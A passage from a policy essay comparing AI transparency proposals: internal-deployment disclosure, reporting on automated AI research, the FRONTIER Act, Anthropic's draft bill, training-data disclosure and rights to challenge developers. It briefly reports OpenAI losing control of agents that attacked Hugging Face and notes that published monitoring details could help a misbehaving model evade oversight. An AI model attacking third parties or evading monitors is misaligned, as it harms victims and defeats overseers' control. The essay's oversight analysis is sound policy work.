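Publicised disputes are probably unusual in other ways too. The critics of Fable 5 were well known in their field, Hugging Face is a technology company, and the Australian government can call a press conference. People with less expertise or a smaller audience may have had equally good complaints that had no effect. Some successful challenges also go unreported, since a customer who emails a developer about a fault and gets it fixed the same day has no reason to tell a reporter. It is therefore unclear from these four cases whether challenges are usually more or less successful than these were.

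The figures of 27 and 80 are a poor measure of how much stays hidden, because they cover only one company and only losses of control during testing. They do not show how many of those incidents anyone tried to challenge. They also include only the incidents that OpenAI knew about, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents attacking Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it.

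## Transparency requirements proposed but not yet law

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, partly because the attack injured nobody. An earlier draft was stricter. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), lawmakers limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally.

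Newer proposals would restore some of these duties and add others. They address four gaps in what outsiders can learn: how developers use their models internally, how much of the work of building new models is now done by AI, whether a company's safeguards are good enough, and what the training data contains. Most would give officials far more information than they would give the public.

### Models at work inside the company

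California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both touch on developers' internal use of models, but neither specifies which facts a developer must report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of those facts. The list would apply to any model a developer uses in work that shapes its own research or systems, such as writing training code or testing other models. This includes models that customers also use, because inside the company they may have access to weights and training systems that no customer can reach.

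The questions fall into four categories:

- Capabilities: how do internal models differ from public ones, for instance in hacking?
- Usage: what tasks do the models do, and do they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- Safety mitigations: what monitoring is in place, and has the company tested whether a model can fool it?
- Governance: which uses does the company forbid, who has access, and what will it do if a model behaves worryingly?

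Companies that object to the full list could start by reporting four things: which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public models, what safeguards apply, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last item may be the most useful to outsiders. If the share fell from 80% to 20% in a year, a journalist could ask why without understanding the code.

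Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer report whenever its internal use of its AI changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The public would get a redacted summary, while regulators or trusted evaluators such as METR would get the details in confidence. The proposal has no penalties of its own because it is meant to guide voluntary reports and those that existing laws require.

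The proposals respond to several objections to disclosure. A detailed account of a monitoring system could help a thief, or a misbehaving model, get around it. Disclosing a jump in the computing power a company uses internally could reveal a new training run and push competitors to speed up their own. A company might also avoid examining its own practices in case it had to disclose the results. Putting the sensitive details in the confidential report would address most of these concerns.

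Letting developers reserve some details for regulators and evaluators protects companies better than it serves the public. Those details include how independently their models work, which is much of what an outsider would want to know. Until people agree on which disclosures are risky, each developer would decide what to publish.

A report could also understate the risks. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. This deterrent depends on somebody discovering that the record is wrong, and in July that took a victim as capable as Hugging Face. Access for outside testers is a better safeguard and is already practical. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since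 let METR examine their most capable internal models.

### AI that builds AI

Other proposals concern one kind of internal use, the automation of AI research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) reports on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, that would have developers tell the federal government how AI helps them develop new models. ARI's blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) describes such a system in detail.

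ARI gives three reasons for treating automated AI research separately. First, it could speed up every other risk until models change faster than officials can revise the rules. Second, people oversee less of the work as automation grows, so it gets harder to start collecting good records. Third, experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will accelerate out of control or stall, and the companies hold the evidence that could settle the question.

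The proposed system borrows from the reports that U.S.-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. They would report quantities an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used by AI working on its own and the share of that AI's output that a person examines. They would also have to show that human oversight is meaningful. Having one supervisor approve 5,000 changes a day would presumably fail ARI's test, which includes whether people can assess the work given its volume and speed.

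The filings would go to the government and stay confidential. The public would get periodic reports of the companies' combined data, plus summaries from only the safety, evaluation and oversight category, one of four. A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This is a sensible way to encourage candour, provided officials can still act on the conduct a truthful filing reveals. ARI's blueprint allows that, because findings can count in deciding whether a developer has followed its own safety framework.

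Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By August 2026 the company's Claude models were leading 26% of its research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. "Leading" means a person sets a goal and checks the result while Claude does most of the work in between.

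The oversight figures are more useful to a challenger. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and its monitoring blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. After automatic filtering and a first review, about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. An outsider can reasonably ask how many serious cases the filters miss. Anthropic could estimate the number by having people check a random sample of the transcripts that no human reviewer saw.

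Nobody can yet compare companies on these measures. Anthropic acknowledges that the line between AI leading the work and AI helping with it is subjective, and that comparisons would need a common method and outside verification. METR assessed Anthropic in November and found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic redacted part of the report, so the company controlled some of what readers could see even in an independent assessment.

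*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Computing power is easier to audit than the quality of supervision. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% for making models more capable, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. The proposal aims to slow AI progress by shifting computing power away from making models more capable, but the figures would also help people who reject that aim. If such a company called safety its first priority, they could ask why it uses only 4% of its computing power for all its other research, including safety.

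The government also needs staff who can understand the filings. The think tank IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, at least $84 million a year, partly so that officials can understand automated AI research.

### The FRONTIER Act

Under SB 53, a company can write a weak framework and still follow it fully. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would let officials set a minimum standard for these frameworks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July.

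A developer's duties depend on its size, and each tier adds to the duties of the tiers below it. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report with each new model; critical incidents reported to the Commerce Department |
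| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Public framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly audit with a redacted public report; reports to officials on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records |

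A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the minimum requirements within 180 days. If Northlake promised only to "consider outside testing where appropriate", the Under Secretary could require a more definite commitment. The Under Secretary could also set standards for how companies justify redactions, something no state law does.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines incidents more broadly than the states do. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it hurts no one, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The report would have gone to the Under Secretary and to any state attorney general who had opted in. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a breach lasting a month could cost about $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

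The licensed verifiers would add the most because, unlike Illinois's auditors, they would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, this test could leave the hospitals badly exposed. Suppose Northlake's model will bring its customers $20 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of enabling an attack that causes hospitals $5 billion in losses. The expected loss is $500 million, so the model passes easily, although the hospitals bear the loss and may get none of the benefit. The definition does not cover who gains and who loses, though the Under Secretary could add conditions through the licensing rules.

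### Keeping verifiers honest

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because it lets competing verifiers improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved proved unsafe.

A drawback of competition between verifiers is that each company would hire its own and might prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence is weak protection, because catastrophes are rare enough that a careless verifier might work for years before one exposed it. The bill does require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's audit office would report on this every year.

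ARI goes further to prevent capture. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers could earn only a limited share of their revenue from any one developer, and both verifiers and government examiners would rotate. Government staff would do all the examinations at first. If enough good verifiers emerged, each developer would eventually choose one for each kind of risk, and the government would assign another. Officials would always decide whether a framework is adequate, because that is a judgment about how much risk the public should bear. But these protections depend on the government hiring many experts who could earn far more at the companies they examine.

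This bill's heavier duties apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so the cost to small firms is a weaker objection to it than to most bills. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that basing the duties on spending lets smaller innovators build technology without needless red tape. The spending test also covers a company that has raised billions from investors but sells little, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold would miss.

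The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. ARI points out that developers are learning to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the thresholds. Congress would then have to pass another law to cover it.

### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's outline

In October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's confidential proposal for a federal bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, presumably the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some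 state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

The dispute over blocking models is largely about who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and the company could then contest the order. ARI would let an emergency order take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would apparently have to persuade a judge while the model stayed in use. Of the three, this approach best protects companies from officials who dislike them and want to punish them, a risk that Anthropic's own fight with the Pentagon makes easy to understand, but it offers the least protection against a model that could do damage within days.

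*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

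The wait could make it more practical to challenge internal use, because outsiders would have time to object before the new model did much work. They would first have to know that the model existed, so the wait would help the public only if the company had to announce when the wait began.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations without waiting for a law to require it. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff, and would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor the published measures. How much the public gains will depend on whether the evaluators can publish findings Anthropic would rather keep private.

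David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This can mean that a large company shapes rules to burden smaller rivals, or that a watchdog becomes too friendly with the company it watches. High thresholds would reduce the first danger. The second is more serious for evaluators who spend months beside the people they assess. ARI's rules on rotation and on moving between jobs would suit these evaluators.

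### State laws and federal rules

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep their general laws, so California could probably still bring a case like its current one against OpenAI, but basing such a case on a breach of SB 53 would be harder.

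Supporters want to avoid 50 different sets of rules. So far there are only three, and they are nearly the same, so the burden of differing rules on companies is mostly a prediction. But in return, state attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and could seek the federal fines, including in states that have no frontier AI law today.

The contents of a federal law would matter more than whether Congress passes one. A frontier developer proposed in June 2026 that Congress adopt the states' laws nationally and then override them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out, so a federal copy would have none either. Under ARI's blueprint, a company could satisfy a state rule by complying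 with an equivalent or stricter federal one, and states could still demand more.

California can also improve its system without waiting for Congress. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues identify three early choices that will shape the system for years: which companies the rules cover, how detailed those companies' frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports. The second choice affects outsiders most, because vague promises are hard to enforce. Ziosi and colleagues also urge California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and argue that the state's experience can guide federal policy. That is a reason for Congress not to end state experiments before they have produced much evidence.

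### Three fallacies about disclosure

Other proposals concern training data, whose problems lawmakers often try to solve by requiring disclosure. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such policies rest on three fallacies: that the required facts will serve lawmakers' purpose, that companies will report them accurately, and that accurate reports will change what companies do. The paper calls the resulting failures the specification, enforcement and impact gaps. One of its main cases is California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data.

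A photographer may want to know whether a developer used her pictures. AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its data includes copyrighted material. The answer will nearly always be yes, because copyright protects a photograph from the moment someone takes it, so she still can't tell whether her own pictures were used. This problem is called the specification gap. She needs "membership access", which would let her submit a picture and learn whether it was in the data, but no current policy requires it.

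AB 2013 does not assign any agency to act if the developer posts nothing or posts something false. California's Attorney General could probably sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but its fines are low. The photographer could also sue, but she would have to show that the missing statement itself cost her money, and she could not collect a penalty. A developer may well prefer that small risk to publishing an admission that helps copyright owners sue it.

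Food labeling rules, which advocates often cite as a model for AI, have also been weakly enforced. In random samples in 1994, US officials found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Officials later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The EU's AI rules are stronger on paper, with a standard template for summaries of training data and large fines, so disclosure laws don't have to be weakly enforced.

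Even if the developer publishes a complete and accurate account, customers may not read it, or may find that every good model was trained in much the same way. The company then loses no business and has no reason to change, which is the impact gap. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to list sesame, producers declared it on more foods because they faced little penalty for listing an allergen too often. A developer could similarly make the uninformative declaration that its data "may include copyrighted works".

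The third fallacy is the least convincing when applied to the photographer. If the disclosure showed that the developer had used her pictures, she could take it to a lawyer, whether or not other customers had read it. The disclosure's value would then depend on whether courts decide that training on copyrighted work is lawful, which no disclosure rule can settle.

Two pending federal bills meet these tests to different degrees. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission write rules requiring companies to publish the source, size and composition of their training data, along with a model's known risks and a summary of its test results. The bill would put an agency in charge, but an overview of sources would still not tell the photographer whether her pictures were used. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements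 Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* quotes a spokesman for ARI, which supports the bill, as saying that transparency encourages companies to compete on safety. That claim is the assumption behind the third fallacy, and it holds only if customers can compare models and switch.

The CLEAR Act would require companies to disclose the copyrighted works used to train a new model before deploying it, Robertson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would require mandatory AI training transparency*. PYMNTS reports that companies that fail to do so would face civil penalties. People could look up a novel in such a list by its title, but they would have trouble finding an untitled photograph among millions unless they could search by image.

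### What each proposal would give the public

| Proposal | For the public | Only for officials or assessors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues, internal use | Redacted summaries | Details of safeguards and of how independently models work | None of its own |
| ARI, automated research | Summaries on safety and oversight; combined data | Quarterly filings; material changes within four business days | Penalties for knowing falsehoods and missing records |
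| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, model reports, redacted audits, register of developers | Incident reports; unredacted records for auditors and verifiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Three published measures | Access like that of internal risk staff | None, as the plan is voluntary |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Overview of data, uses, risks and tests | Nothing further specified | Federal Trade Commission rules |

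The FRONTIER Act would help the public most directly, because people could read both an auditor's findings and the company's own account. ARI's reporting plan would mainly help officials. They may be the right people to receive details of unreleased research, but citizens would have to trust that officials were reading the filings.

### Rights of challenge to go with disclosure

The hospitals could learn a lot about Northlake under these proposals, but there might still be no one required to hear their complaints. ARI's blueprint allows a developer's incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure to prompt a special examination, but mentions no such role for public complaints. The summary of the FRONTIER Act describes hearings for developers that want to contest an order, but none for people who think officials should have issued one.

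Three additions would change this. The first is to give an independent reviewer access to material about the model itself, such as the exact version the company tested, the full results and the relevant logs. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would already have most of this, so the law would mainly need to let an outsider with a complaint put a question to them. For the missing risk tiers, a verifier could have checked OpenAI's records and reported whether its staff had assigned any, without publishing the tests.

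Courts have sometimes ordered AI companies to give outsiders access to training data. Shen and colleagues describe a ruling in a copyright case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, that let the owners of written works inspect OpenAI's data. They also warn that an inspector who only searches for matching text could miss paraphrases and translations. Reviewers therefore need technical skill as well as permission, and a small hospital association could not be expected to supply that skill.

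The second addition would require developers to answer complaints about specific promises, with reasons, by a fixed date. If a developer produced no evidence, the reviewer could rule against it, as Appeals Centre Europe can when a platform withholds a disputed post. Answering complaints could be expensive, especially now that people can use chatbots to write them in bulk. A law could cover only the largest developers, require each complaint to identify the promise at issue, and let the reviewer combine complaints that raise the same point. Developers could limit the risk to trade secrets and security by sending sensitive evidence only to the reviewer and giving the public only their answers.

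The third is a public register of complaints and their outcomes. Each entry could give the developer's name, the promise at issue, the date the developer replied and the reviewer's decision. Both of the Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI would have had entries, and readers could have seen whether anyone had settled them. A register would also reveal patterns that separate complainants would miss, such as ten complaints about the same vague clause. It could also spread baseless accusations, so it should list a complaint only after the reviewer has found that it raises a real question, and show which complaints are undecided.

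These rights would work best for broken promises that can still be fixed. Where a release could do harm before the reviewer ruled, a faster remedy would be to let the reviewer delay the release while checking only whether the promised outside test had taken place. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could not be used for this, because the Secretary of Commerce would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a missing test report does not prove one.
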